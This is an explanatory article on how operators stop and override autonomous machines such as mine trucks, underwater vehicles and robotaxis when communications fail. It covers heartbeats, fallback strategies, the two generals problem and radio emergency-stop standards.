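# Stopping and Overriding Autonomous Machines Beyond Reliable Communications

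## Why a stop command may never arrive

Autonomous machines, including some haul trucks, survey submarines, tractors and rescue robots, work for long stretches without anyone steering them. Each has a supervisor, who watches one or more machines from a distance and can intervene. In a factory, intervening can be as simple as pressing a red button wired to the machine. In a mine or under an ice shelf, the command has to travel by radio or sound and may arrive late or not at all. Operators therefore need ways to stop or correct these machines even when communications fail.

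In March 2026 a team from Japan's National Institute of Polar Research was testing MONACA, an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), at the Totten Glacier in Antarctica, aiming for a longer run without a cable than before, up to two kilometres. On 15 March the vehicle completed several runs as planned, and around midday the acoustic positioning system indicated that it had surfaced, but nobody could see it. Polar Journal reported that experts assume ice, wind and currents had shifted and left MONACA stuck beneath a floe. The team repeatedly sent acoustic commands for it to dive again and surface elsewhere, and searched until evening without success. Nobody sighted it for six days. Cowing (2026), in *Ocean Planet Exploration*, carried the institute's report of the recovery on 26 March.

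If MONACA does not appear at the surface, the commands may never have reached it, it may have received them while trapped by ice, or it may have dived as ordered and come up under a different floe. Each case would call for a different next step, and resending the commands does not by itself show which one occurred.

### What breaks the link

Underground, radio usually needs a line of sight between nodes, and digging keeps changing which nodes have one. Malm, Pakkala and Heikkilä (2023) report in *Autonomous mobile machines in mines using 5G enabled operational safety principles* that a single tunnel advances roughly 18 metres a day, and that one mine digs 10 kilometres or more of new tunnel a year. Mines run cable through the stable parts and rely on wireless at the tunnel ends, where the layout changes fastest. Some areas have too little roof support for people to enter, so no one can walk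 up to the machine and press a stop button. Even within coverage, a machine moving between Wi-Fi stations loses contact because it has to drop one connection before it makes the next. In open pits, blasting and digging move the walls, so a truck may lose the line of sight to the mast that it had a month earlier.

Seawater conducts electricity and absorbs ordinary radio signals over a very short distance, so a submerged vehicle receives its commands as sound, which is slower and less dependable. When farmland lacks coverage, it is often because phone companies build masts where their customers are, and a tractor can spend the whole day out of range. In a collapsed building, concrete and steel lie between a robot and its operator. The earthquake or storm that brought the building down may also have cut power to the local network, and any part still working has to carry everyone else's calls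 as well.

Malm and colleagues list seven faults that safety-related communication must guard against: a message may be repeated, lost, inserted from another source, received out of order, corrupted, delayed, or mistaken for a message of another type or from another address. A stop command that arrives corrupted is still lost when the receiver correctly discards it.

A late stop command lengthens the stopping distance. In an example from Malm and colleagues, a machine travelling at 10 metres per second takes one second to brake to a standstill, covering 5 metres if the braking is even. If the command is delayed by one second, the machine travels another 10 metres before the brakes come on, twice the braking distance.

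### What silence can mean

If a truck's receiver has picked up nothing for ten seconds, the supervisor may have seen no reason to send anything, or may have pressed stop nine seconds ago and a rock face blocked the signal. The receiver's record is empty in both cases, so no software can tell from it which happened.

The supervisor has the reverse problem when a stop command goes out and no confirmation comes back. The truck may still be driving because the command got lost, it may have stopped and the confirmation got lost, or its electrical system may have died, in which case it could be stopped or rolling. A supervisor who wrongly believes the truck is still moving loses some hours of production, but one who wrongly believes it has stopped may send a mechanic out in front of it.

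Under water, this uncertainty can remain even after a search. The University of Gothenburg's seven-metre AUV, Ran, followed preprogrammed routes beneath ice 200 to 500 metres thick, without continuous contact with its ship. In early 2024 it failed to appear at its meeting point in Antarctica, and searches with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing. Ran's research programme, the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, reported that Ran was very likely still deep under the Dotson Ice Shelf. "All we know is that something unexpected happened under the ice," the project leader, Anna Wåhlin, said in the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*.

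Even a formal inquiry may be unable to tell whether a machine aborted its mission on command or lost power. After the British vehicle Autosub2 disappeared under an Antarctic ice shelf, investigators could not examine it and had to estimate how likely each failure was. In the *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, Strutt (2006) judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely.

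Backup equipment on the vehicle does not remove the ambiguity. The deep-sea robot ABE carried several independent systems for bringing it back, according to Maritime Professional's *Deep-Sea Robot Lost at Sea*. It reached the seafloor, released its descent weights and levelled off to check its ballast. The ship then stopped receiving acoustic returns from both of the robot's transponders. But losing contact is weak evidence that a vehicle is lost. Taylor, writing for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, described how the ship Okeanos found an underwater glider bobbing at the surface after it had been missing for 30 days. Marks on the hull suggested a collision, perhaps with a passing ship, but nobody knew what had happened to the glider during that time.

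### The two generals problem

Computer scientists have proved that asking for a confirmation, and then for a confirmation of the confirmation, never leads to certainty for both sides, however long the exchange continues. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, present the problem as a story about two generals, which they credit to the computer scientist Jim Gray.

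Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops on either side of an enemy-held valley. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who normally takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured.

General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so A will not attack yet. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives, but B does not know that it did. B knows that A will not attack without it, so B cannot attack either. A must then acknowledge the acknowledgement, without knowing whether this last message arrives. Although every message arrives, the generals never reach a point where both can attack.

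The proof is by induction on the number of delivered messages. With no messages delivered, B has not heard of the plan and no joint attack can happen. Suppose that *k* delivered messages are not enough, but that *k* + 1 would be. Whoever sends the final message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The plan must guarantee that both generals attack or neither does, so the other general must attack even if the final message is lost. The final message therefore makes no difference, and *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. So no number of delivered messages is enough, and the only plan that never sends one division out alone is one under which nobody attacks.

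The generals lack common knowledge, which would require both to know of the attack, both to know that both know, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge.

The generals' problem also applies to a stop command. When a mechanic has to cross a driverless truck's haul road, the mine's operator wants to guarantee that the mechanic crosses only if the truck stops, and that the truck stops only if the mechanic will cross, since a stopped truck moves no ore. If the link can drop any message, no exchange of messages can guarantee both. Allowing the two actions to happen at different times doesn't help. Halpern and Moses show that no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will.

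Dropping the second guarantee removes most of the difficulty. The truck stops whenever it receives the command, stays stopped until someone releases it, and sends one confirmation. The mechanic waits for that confirmation before crossing. If it is lost, the truck stands idle while the mechanic waits, but nobody gets hurt. The theorem therefore allows a safe stop, but not one that is also never wasted. It does not cover the simpler failure in which the command itself is lost and the truck drives on.

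Repeating a command improves the odds that it arrives. Halpern and Moses note that the generals can coordinate with high probability, given suitable assumptions about delivery. If each copy of a command had an independent one-in-ten chance of getting lost, three copies would all fail once in a thousand times, and six copies once in a million. But the losses may not be independent. If a truck is behind a rock wall, the same wall can block all six copies.

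A shared clock helps more, because no message has to get through. Halpern and Moses observe that if everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. If a supervisor and a machine start the day with the rule "halt at five", a broken link cannot undo that agreement.

### Stops, emergency stops and overrides

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop according to what happens to the power.

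- **Stop category 0** removes power from the actuators (the motors and other parts that produce motion) immediately. The "safe torque off" function of an electric drive is an example: it cuts the supply that lets the motor turn. The circuits are simple, which makes high reliability easier to reach. But a truck on a ramp can roll when its power goes, unless brakes hold it, and some machines are dangerous to cut off at speed.
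- **Stop category 1** brings the machine to rest under control, with power still available, and removes the power once it is at rest. A loaded haul truck that slows in its lane under powered braking and then shuts off its drive has made such a stop.
- **Stop category 2** also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on. An industrial robot may hold still in this way while a person is near it, ready to resume quickly. Malm and colleagues warn that this is not safe without additional measures. In the robot's case, sensors watch for movement and trigger a category 0 stop if they detect any.

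An emergency stop is a stop function that a person starts with a single deliberate action to avert or reduce a hazard. It takes precedence over every other function of the machine and must be of category 0 or 1. Restarting takes two manual steps, an acknowledgement and then a start. An ordinary stop, used to end a shift or let another vehicle pass, is far more common and is gentler on the equipment and the load.

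An override is a human command that replaces the machine's current plan, whether or not it halts the machine. The order for MONACA to dive and surface elsewhere was an override. A stop command would not have helped, because the team wanted the vehicle to move. This situation is common for machines far from help, so a supervisor who can only halt a machine may lack the command they need.

### Three means of control

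The most direct of the three means is an active stop, in which the machine stops because it receives a stop signal. The radio version of the red button works this way. An active stop lets a person act on a danger that the machine's sensors have not picked up, but it is the only one of the three that needs a working link at the moment of danger.

The second means is a passive stop, in which the machine halts because it has not received a valid signal. The sender repeats a short message, called a heartbeat, at a fixed interval, and a dead-man timer on the machine starts the stop if the next one does not arrive in time. This removes part of the ambiguity described above, because when a heartbeat is due every second, a few seconds without one cannot mean that the supervisor had nothing to send. Under a lease, which applies the same idea over longer periods, permission to operate ends at a set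 time unless the operator renews it. The supervisor can also stop the machine deliberately by ceasing to send. If the timer works, the machine will stop by a time the supervisor can calculate, and no confirmation is needed. European machinery law already requires cableless machines to stop automatically when correct control signals fail to arrive.

With a passive stop, the machine works only while the link is up, so every dropout reduces output. Malm and colleagues treat this as a productivity issue in the large majority of cases, because the machine ends up in a safe condition. They make an exception for functions such as stability control, cooling and ventilation, where stopping is itself hazardous.

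The third means is to have the machine stop at a self-limit, a bound on position, depth, time or energy that it enforces without outside help. In April 2014 the Bluefin-21, an AUV searching the Indian Ocean for the missing Malaysian airliner, dropped below its 4,500-metre limit on its first dive of the search. A built-in safety feature forced it back to the surface, according to Bloomberg's *AUV Aborts Subsea Search for Flight MH370* (2014). Investigators got six hours of data, less than half the planned amount, but did not lose the vehicle.

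Self-limits need no communications link, so they are the natural safeguard to invest in for machines that work where signals cannot reach. Ran's replacement, due in the winter of 2026/2027, will have improved navigation and, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*, "more robust decision support for emergencies". Self-limits work only if someone has foreseen the danger and given the machine a way to measure it. A depth limit, for example, does not help a vehicle stuck at the surface under a floe.

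## Deciding what the machine should do when it must stop

Designers have to decide in advance what a machine will do when a missed heartbeat or a depth limit makes it give up its plan. They choose a safe state, meaning a condition that continues to preserve safety, and a fallback, which is what the machine does by itself when it loses the link or reaches a limit. The safe state need not be a standstill. It makes sense to choose it before designing the radio or the timer, because it determines which parts must still work after a failure. A machine that only has to switch off its motors needs a reliable switch, while one that has to drive to a lay-by needs steering, brakes, sensors and a map.

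Standards for automated cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car reaches when it has to stop. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, warn that this state carries the least risk in the circumstances but is not necessarily safe. They list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to make such a stop, including a radio dead spot, flash ice, a failed power supply and a passenger who interferes. A car that stops in a dead spot is in working order and could drive on within a minute, while one that loses power may need a tow truck, so the same response is unlikely to suit both.

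A designer has six main options: cut the power, brake and hold, drive to a refuge, return to the last place with a link, go home, or finish the task.

### Cutting the power

Cutting the power is the simplest option, and the machine needs no energy or computation to remain in the resulting state. This suits a conveyor, or a robot arm with brakes on its joints, but it endangers whatever the motors were holding up.

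A walking robot is the extreme case because it stays upright by continually adjusting its joints and placing its feet, so it falls over when it loses power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, studied this problem at Siemens with a Unitree G1, a humanoid that carried small cubes between two workstations. In their chosen safe state, the robot stands still and balances with its power on. Halting too abruptly can also topple it, and if the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first.

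The G1 received its safety messages over industrial Wi-Fi, and a dead-man timer triggered the stop if they no longer arrived. The team interrupted the messages in four ways, three times each: switching off the Wi-Fi access point, disconnecting an antenna or the wired network link, and stopping the safety controller that sent the messages. In all twelve trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

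Twelve trials provide little evidence about rare falls. A robot that fell in one stop out of five would still complete twelve in a row without falling about 7% of the time. Ding and colleagues cite a dangerous failure rate of about 1.5 per billion hours for a conventional emergency stop in which two monitored switches cut the power. They have no comparable figure for the G1, whose balance depends on proprietary software running on an ordinary computer, and they don't claim that the complete system meets a certified safety level.

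### Braking and holding

A machine that brakes and holds stops where it is and keeps its brakes on. This fallback needs no route or map, so it can work even when the sensors have failed. It suits a slow pallet truck in a closed warehouse with nothing close behind it. On a public road, it endangers the people behind the machine and anyone who needs the space the machine occupies.

*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines the risk of a rear-end collision when a remotely driven car loses its link and brakes. The cars it considers cannot drive themselves, so nobody is driving once the link drops. Driver-assistance features cannot take over, because lane keeping and cruise control require a person to monitor them, and automatic emergency braking only reduces the harm from an imminent crash. The car therefore cannot carry on, and braking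 at once seems the obvious response. But the driver behind cannot see that the link is lost, so the brake lights are the first sign of the stop, without the warning that a red light or a child in the road would give.

To see how often this could end in a collision, the team took drone recordings of traffic on a straight city road and picked out about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another. From each moment, they simulated the front vehicle losing its link and braking at 3.41 metres per second squared, a firm rate but well short of the physical limit. They used two models of the driver behind. In one, the driver brakes at a constant rate after a delay. In the other, the driver adjusts the braking to the gap and the speeds.

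| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions, firm braking in front | Collisions, half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

Gentler braking reduces the gap the car behind needs to avoid a collision. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and the second driver reacts after two seconds, then brakes at the firm rate. If the front car brakes at that rate too, the second driver needs a gap of 28 metres. If the front car brakes half as hard, about 7 metres is enough, but the front car then takes 57 metres to stop instead of 28, with nobody steering.

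These percentages are not crash rates, because successive video frames of the same two vehicles count separately and the simulation leaves out how often links fail and how often someone is following closely. Brettin and colleagues use the simulation only to show that such collisions are plausible in everyday traffic.

Their risk assessment follows ISO 21448, a standard for hazards caused by inadequate vehicle design, even when nothing is broken. When the link is lost, the car brakes hard, which is dangerous if another vehicle is close behind. Neither the disconnected operator nor the surprised driver behind can reliably prevent a collision, and a rear impact above roughly 4 to 10 km/h counts as harmful. A heavy truck behind would make it much worse. Since human drivers rarely brake that hard without a visible reason, these crashes would add to existing ones. The team concludes that immediate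 hard braking is not a proper fallback in this setting but does not offer a finished alternative. Other researchers suggest that the operator keep a "free corridor" clear ahead of the car so that it can brake more gently. If the corridor is too long, the operator may have to drive very slowly to keep it clear, and if it is too short, the car has to brake hard again.

### When too many cars wait for an answer

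On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may cross, and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests and then a backlog.

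According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California regulator, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, their requests began to far exceed the usual volume. Some cars waited at intersections for a reply, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

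A small shortage of staff can produce long waits. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds per request and together answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After 55 minutes it holds 275 requests, and the newest will wait almost 14 minutes. The stopped cars also add to the congestion, which can create more requests. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam, Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

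Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Only 829 Waymo cars operated there during those hours, and one car could stop several times, so some news and city accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic as well as those involving dark signals.

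The remaining stops still disrupted emergency response. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The people who could have moved the cars were hard to reach. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) put the remote workforce at 70 people for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

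Waymo describes slow answers rather than a failed radio link. The effect on a car waiting at an intersection is the same, so an unanswered request needs its own time limit and fallback, just as a lost link does. Smith argues that a car should not count as having reached a minimal risk condition if it merely pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

To deal with power cuts, Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. In November 2026 the company paused its San Francisco service again, after cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

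### Moving before stopping

A robotaxi or haul truck whose sensors and steering still work could leave the lane before it stops. Driving to a refuge, such as a road shoulder or a marked bay, keeps it from obstructing others, but only if the refuge is well chosen. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes several driverless cars in Austin that pulled over during severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

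Moving to a refuge can itself do harm. Tandon and colleagues list a case in which a driverless car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit. The car, operated by Cruise, had stopped, but its software misjudged what had happened and the car tried to pull over while she was underneath it. Staying put would have been better. Moving to a refuge is therefore a poor choice after a collision, or whenever the machine cannot tell what is around it.

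Returning to the last place with a link gives the supervisor a chance to take over again, often after a short trip along a route the machine has just covered. This suits a small inspection robot in an empty tunnel. But the route may have changed, or another machine may have moved in behind the first. The link may also have failed at the other end, in which case the machine will have no link at the old spot either.

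A machine that returns home, as many drones do, reaches people who can inspect and repair it, so nobody has to go out to it. Returning home takes more energy than going to a nearby refuge and usually exposes the machine to more hazards. Machines that all set off together can also block each other. During the power cut, Waymo had its cars pull over and park so it could return them to the depots in waves. An underwater vehicle beneath ice may have no clear way up, so its designers can't assume that surfacing is safe.

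The machine should finish its task when leaving it half-finished would be the most dangerous option. A care robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair, for example, should not freeze with the patient in the air. The task must have an end point that the machine can reach soon, such as setting the patient down rather than completing the afternoon's deliveries, because the supervisor may have been trying to cancel that task.

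### Fallback ladders

Designers can combine these options in a ladder, which tries a milder response first and moves to a harsher one if that fails or takes too long. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose one with six steps. Applied to the care robot, it would work as follows:

1. The robot switches to a restricted mode with fewer permitted actions.
2. It slows down.
3. It completes the current movement as far as a safe intermediate position, with the patient supported.
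4. It requests that a qualified person take over.
5. If nobody does so in time, it makes a controlled stop.
6. For the most serious faults, it makes an emergency stop, which may cut the power at once.

A serious fault, such as a collision or excessive force, can take the robot straight to the last step. Eide and Holt have not tested the proposal, and they leave the time limit for each step to be set for each task. Without those limits, a robot following the ladder can put off the stop indefinitely. If the robot may spend 5 seconds slowing down, 20 reaching a safe position and 60 waiting for a person, the controlled stop may begin as late as 85 seconds after the fault.

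The milder steps also tend to need more working equipment. A machine that loses its steering on the way to a refuge has to abandon the trip and brake. The harshest step isn't necessarily the safest. Cutting the power as a last step would make the humanoid fall, so its designers would need to keep people clear or find another last step.

### A loaded truck on a ramp

Suppose a driverless truck weighing 400 tonnes with its load is climbing out of a mine at 12 km/h, on a ramp with a 10% grade, when it loses its communications link. There is a level bay 250 metres ahead. The dump where it is due to unload is 1.5 kilometres away, beyond a junction that staffed vehicles use. The last place with a link is 400 metres back down the ramp. The figures are invented, but the decision about what the truck should do is realistic.

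Cutting the power alone is the worst choice. With rolling resistance at 2% of its weight, the truck coasts to a halt within 5 metres and then starts to roll backwards. Ten seconds later it has rolled 39 metres and reached 28 km/h. Holding it requires a braking force equal to the weight of about 40 tonnes. Spring-applied brakes, which engage when they lose pressure, could provide this without power, but the designer would have to check that they can hold the full load on this slope.

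Braking and holding under power is much better. The truck stops within a few metres, and the risk of being hit from behind is smaller than on a city street because climbing trucks are slow and the mine can enforce a distance between them. However, the stopped truck blocks the ramp, which may be the only way out of the pit for other trucks and an ambulance.

The bay is 75 seconds away at the present speed. Driving there is a reasonable first choice if the truck's brakes, steering and sensors pass their checks and the mine keeps people on foot off the ramp. The designer might limit the drive to 90 seconds and 260 metres, after which the truck brakes wherever it is. It also brakes if it meets an obstacle or fails a check. Wherever it stops, it applies the parking brake, confirms that the brake is holding, and only then shuts off the drive.

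| Option | Main consequence on this ramp | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Rolls backwards unless the brakes hold | Only after the parking brake holds |
| Brake and hold | Blocks the ramp | Use if the bay is out of reach or a check fails |
| Drive to the bay | Moves for 75 seconds without a link | First choice if people are kept off the ramp |
| Return to the last link | Reverses 400 metres towards following trucks | Reject |
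| Go home | Long trip through other traffic | Reject |
| Finish the task | Drives for 7.5 minutes and crosses the junction | Reject |

### Does a fallback that keeps moving weaken human control?

For those 75 seconds, nobody can stop the truck remotely. A critic could say that a machine should not move at all once it has lost contact with its supervisor, and that designers who let it move have handed the decision to the machine.

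Part of the answer is that people made the decision earlier, when they chose the bay, the route and the time limit. Eide and Holt also distinguish withdrawing a machine's authority from physically stopping it. As soon as the link drops, the truck can lose its permission to haul ore and keep only its permission to drive to the bay. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop procedure that ends in a safe state, which is different from requiring an instant halt.

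People can also keep control over the restart. Kröger and Brettin report that ISO 23793-1, a standard for automated vehicles, always requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes after such a stop. They caution that mistakes are likely, because a supervisor who has had little to do for hours must suddenly understand what went wrong, perhaps from incomplete data and with several vehicles waiting. The cars waiting in San Francisco showed that requiring a person's decision does not help much if that person has no time to make it.

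The objection is still right that silence may mean the supervisor pressed stop and the command got lost. A designer should therefore ask whether the fallback would be acceptable even if the missing message was an emergency stop. It may be acceptable on a ramp closed to people on foot, if the truck's sensors can still halt it for an obstacle. If a mechanic could be standing between the truck and the bay, the truck should brake where it is, even though that blocks the ramp.

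## Building an emergency stop that works by radio

A mechanic working near the truck on that ramp may carry a radio transmitter with a red emergency stop button. In a factory, such a button breaks a circuit wired to the machine by cable. The mechanic's button has no cable, so its designers have to replace the circuit with a stream of messages and decide what the truck does when the stream stops. The international standard for this equipment is IEC 62745. The edition in force is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (2017), and a second edition exists only as a draft, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025).

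### From the button to the brake

When the mechanic presses the button, the movement forces the button's electrical contacts apart, even if they have stuck together. The button then latches down, so the stop command continues after the mechanic lets go. If the latch breaks, pressing the button must still send the command.

The transmitter, called the remote station, puts the command into a frame, a short packet of bits. The frame also contains an address code, which identifies the intended receiver, and an error detection code, which the transmitter calculates from the other bits. The receiver on the truck, called the base station, repeats the calculation. It discards the frame if the result differs or if the address belongs to another machine. A frame that passes both checks is a valid signal.

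If a valid frame contains a stop command, the base station switches its stop outputs off. A stop output is typically a pair of relay contacts that must stay closed for the machine to run, so a cut wire or a loss of power at the base station also stops the truck. The truck's control system then shuts off propulsion and applies the brakes. On the ramp, this should be a category 1 stop.

A radio stop can work quickly. For *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time*, Beuster, Doebbert and colleagues (2024) built a small production cell with robots and conveyor belts. The stop signal travelled by short-range radio to a collecting station, then over a private 5G network to the controller, and back the same way. The response took 66.8 milliseconds on average and 113.5 at most. Adding up the longest delay measured in each part of the route gave a worst case of 149.6 milliseconds. A hand moving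 at 2 metres per second covers 0.3 metres in that time, so the robot needs at least that much clearance. A truck travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres before it began to brake. But the 5G antenna was only about 7 metres away and in plain view, and the messages did not yet use a full safety protocol, so delays in a mine would probably be longer.

### When the frames stop arriving

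When someone presses the stop button, some transmitters send a stop command and then go silent. This produces an active stop, which IEC notes can be quicker because the base station does not have to wait to confirm that the signal is gone. Other transmitters only go silent, so they rely entirely on a passive stop.

The transmitter has to keep sending a heartbeat when nobody is touching the controls, so that the base station can treat silence as a reason to stop. The heartbeat consists of neutral frames, in which every operating command is in a position that cannot start a hazardous movement. If no valid frame arrives in time, the base station makes what the standard calls an automatic stop, which nobody has to trigger by hand. A detected fault in a safety-related part of the radio equipment also causes an automatic stop.

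The manufacturer declares how long the base station will wait, based on a risk assessment of the machine. Under the standard, the wait should not exceed half a second. In that time, a truck moving at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres before the brakes come on. An active stop that arrives within a tenth of a second reduces that distance to at most 1 metre.

A half-second limit suits a loader that someone is driving by radio, or a truck with a mechanic beside it. Under that limit, though, the truck on the ramp could not spend 75 seconds driving to the bay. The automatic stop is required only while the radio equipment controls the machine, so a mine could apply the short limit whenever a handheld transmitter is in use on the ramp and allow the longer fallback when nobody is there.

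People must also be able to disable the transmitter easily, for example by taking out the battery without a tool. The machine then makes a passive stop. If several people carry transmitters for the same machine, disabling one triggers an automatic stop, because the person holding it no longer has a working emergency stop.

### Starting again after the link returns

Suppose an operator is driving a loader by radio, with the joystick pushed forward, when a rock wall blocks the signal. The loader stops, but the operator keeps pushing the joystick. A colleague walks up to see what is wrong, and then the signal comes back. If the base station acted on the next valid frame, the loader would drive into the colleague.

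To prevent this, the standard requires that, after a lost connection, the base station ignore any command that could start a hazardous movement until it has received a neutral frame. The transmitter can send this frame only once the operator has released the joystick. The operator must then take a new, deliberate action, such as pushing the joystick again. The same applies when someone switches the transmitter on or changes its battery, since a control may have jammed in the meantime.

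Releasing the latched button on an emergency stop only acknowledges the stop, so the machine still needs a separate start. Under ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops, the instructions must also include inspecting the machine before the reset, according to the summary of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). For radio equipment, IEC also requires someone to release the button on the transmitter that sent the stop and on every other transmitter where somebody pressed it. Disconnecting and reconnecting the power must not clear the stop, and no reset may be possible while the equipment has a detected fault.

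Another problem is that a person with a portable transmitter can reset the stop from behind a building, without seeing the machine. The standard suggests that it can be useful to add a fixed reset button where a person can see that the danger area is clear.

These rules cover the outputs of the radio equipment. An autonomous machine also has a stored route, which its controller could resume as soon as the stop output closes again. Its designers therefore have to make the controller wait for a new start command as well.

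### SIL, PL and PFH

Engineers specify how reliable a stop must be using PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it could leave the stop unable to work when someone needs it, even if it causes no accident. A PFH of 10⁻⁶ means one such failure per million hours on average. That is about 114 years for one machine running continuously, or about 14 months for a fleet of 100.

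Two sets of grades divide PFH into bands. Safety integrity levels (SIL) run from 1 to 3 for machinery, and performance levels (PL) run from a to e. Higher numbers and later letters mean fewer dangerous failures.

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b or c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e |

A low PFH is not enough to earn a grade. The software must also be written and checked using methods the standards prescribe, which are stricter for higher grades, because nobody can calculate a failure rate for software the way they can for a relay.

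The required level depends on the risk without the safety function. Malm and colleagues describe a method for estimating that risk from how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. A truck that hits a mechanic can kill, so the injury is classed as severe. If mechanics go near the truck only briefly and a few times per shift, exposure is in the lower class. If they also could not escape, the required level is PL d. With frequent exposure, it would be PL e.

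IEC requires every safety-related stop to meet at least SIL 1 or PL c, and no single fault may disable it. Designers usually meet the second requirement with two channels, for example two relays in series, either of which can stop the machine. Malm and colleagues report that emergency stops typically need a higher level, PL d, although PL c is acceptable where the risks are minor.

The level applies to the whole chain from button to brake controls. The chain can be no better than its weakest part, and the failure rates of its parts add up. If the button and transmitter contribute 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the base station 3 × 10⁻⁷ and the brake controls 4 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 9 × 10⁻⁷. A PFH limit of 10⁻⁶ then leaves only 10⁻⁷ for errors in the messages themselves.

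### How many damaged frames may get through

Occasionally, enough bits flip in the right places that a damaged frame still matches its error detection code, and the base station may then read a stop command as a drive command.

IEC 62745 gives manufacturers two ways to limit the risk of accepting a damaged frame. They can show that the probability of accepting one is below 10⁻⁸ per frame, assuming that the radio channel gets one bit in a thousand wrong. Or they can show that any two valid frames differ in at least four bits, or in one-twentieth of the frame's bits if that is more.

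For safety functions, both the 2017 edition and the draft add a limit per hour:

Λ = R × ν × b

Here R is the probability of accepting a damaged frame, ν is the maximum number of safety-related messages per hour, and b is the maximum number of base stations listening. The residual error rate per hour, Λ, must be less than 1% of the function's PFH.

Suppose a transmitter sends 10 messages a second to one truck, and the PFH limit for the stop is 10⁻⁶. The calculation is as follows:

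- Ten messages a second make 36,000 an hour, so ν = 36,000 and b = 1.
- One per cent of 10⁻⁶ is 10⁻⁸, so R × 36,000 must be less than 10⁻⁸.
- R must therefore be less than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³.

This is about 36,000 times stricter than the general limit. A system that barely met the general limit would accept a damaged frame about once every 2,800 hours, or every four months of continuous operation, if the channel were always that noisy. If the same transmitter sent an all-stop to 20 trucks, R would have to be below 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, because any of the 20 base stations could accept a damaged frame.

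The difference determines how long the error detection code must be. For example, an 80-bit frame might use a code that always catches up to three flipped bits. If one bit in a thousand flips, the chance that four or more flip in a frame is about 1.5 in a million. As a rough approximation, a 16-bit code misses one such frame in 65,536, which gives an R of 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹. That easily meets the general limit but is about 80 times too high for the emergency stop. A 32-bit code lowers R to about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is low enough even for the 20 trucks.

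However, codes of the same length differ in how well they detect errors. Malm and colleagues warn that a code can be excellent on average and still miss particular errors of only a few bits, so designers have to choose one that suits the length of their frames.

Only damaged frames that the base station accepts add to Λ. If the station rejects too many frames in a row, the timer runs out and the machine stops unnecessarily.

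### Safe messages over an untrusted network

A mine or factory rarely has a radio network that serves only its stop buttons. The stop system's messages may pass through access points, switches and routers that also carry video and office traffic and were not designed for safety. Proving that each device meets a safety standard would be slow and would have to be repeated after changes to the network.

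Engineers avoid this by treating the network as a "black channel", which means that they assume nothing about how well it works. They put all the safety checks in the equipment at the two ends. Malm and colleagues match each kind of message fault with checks that can detect it, including these:

| Fault | Check at the receiving end |
|---|---|
| Corrupted message | Error detection code |
| Repeated message, or one out of order | Sequence number or time stamp |
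| Lost message | Gap in the sequence numbers |
| Delayed message | Time stamp and a time limit |
| Message from the wrong source | Identifiers for sender and receiver |

The alternative is a "white channel", in which every part of the network meets the safety standard. It makes most sense for a short, dedicated connection.

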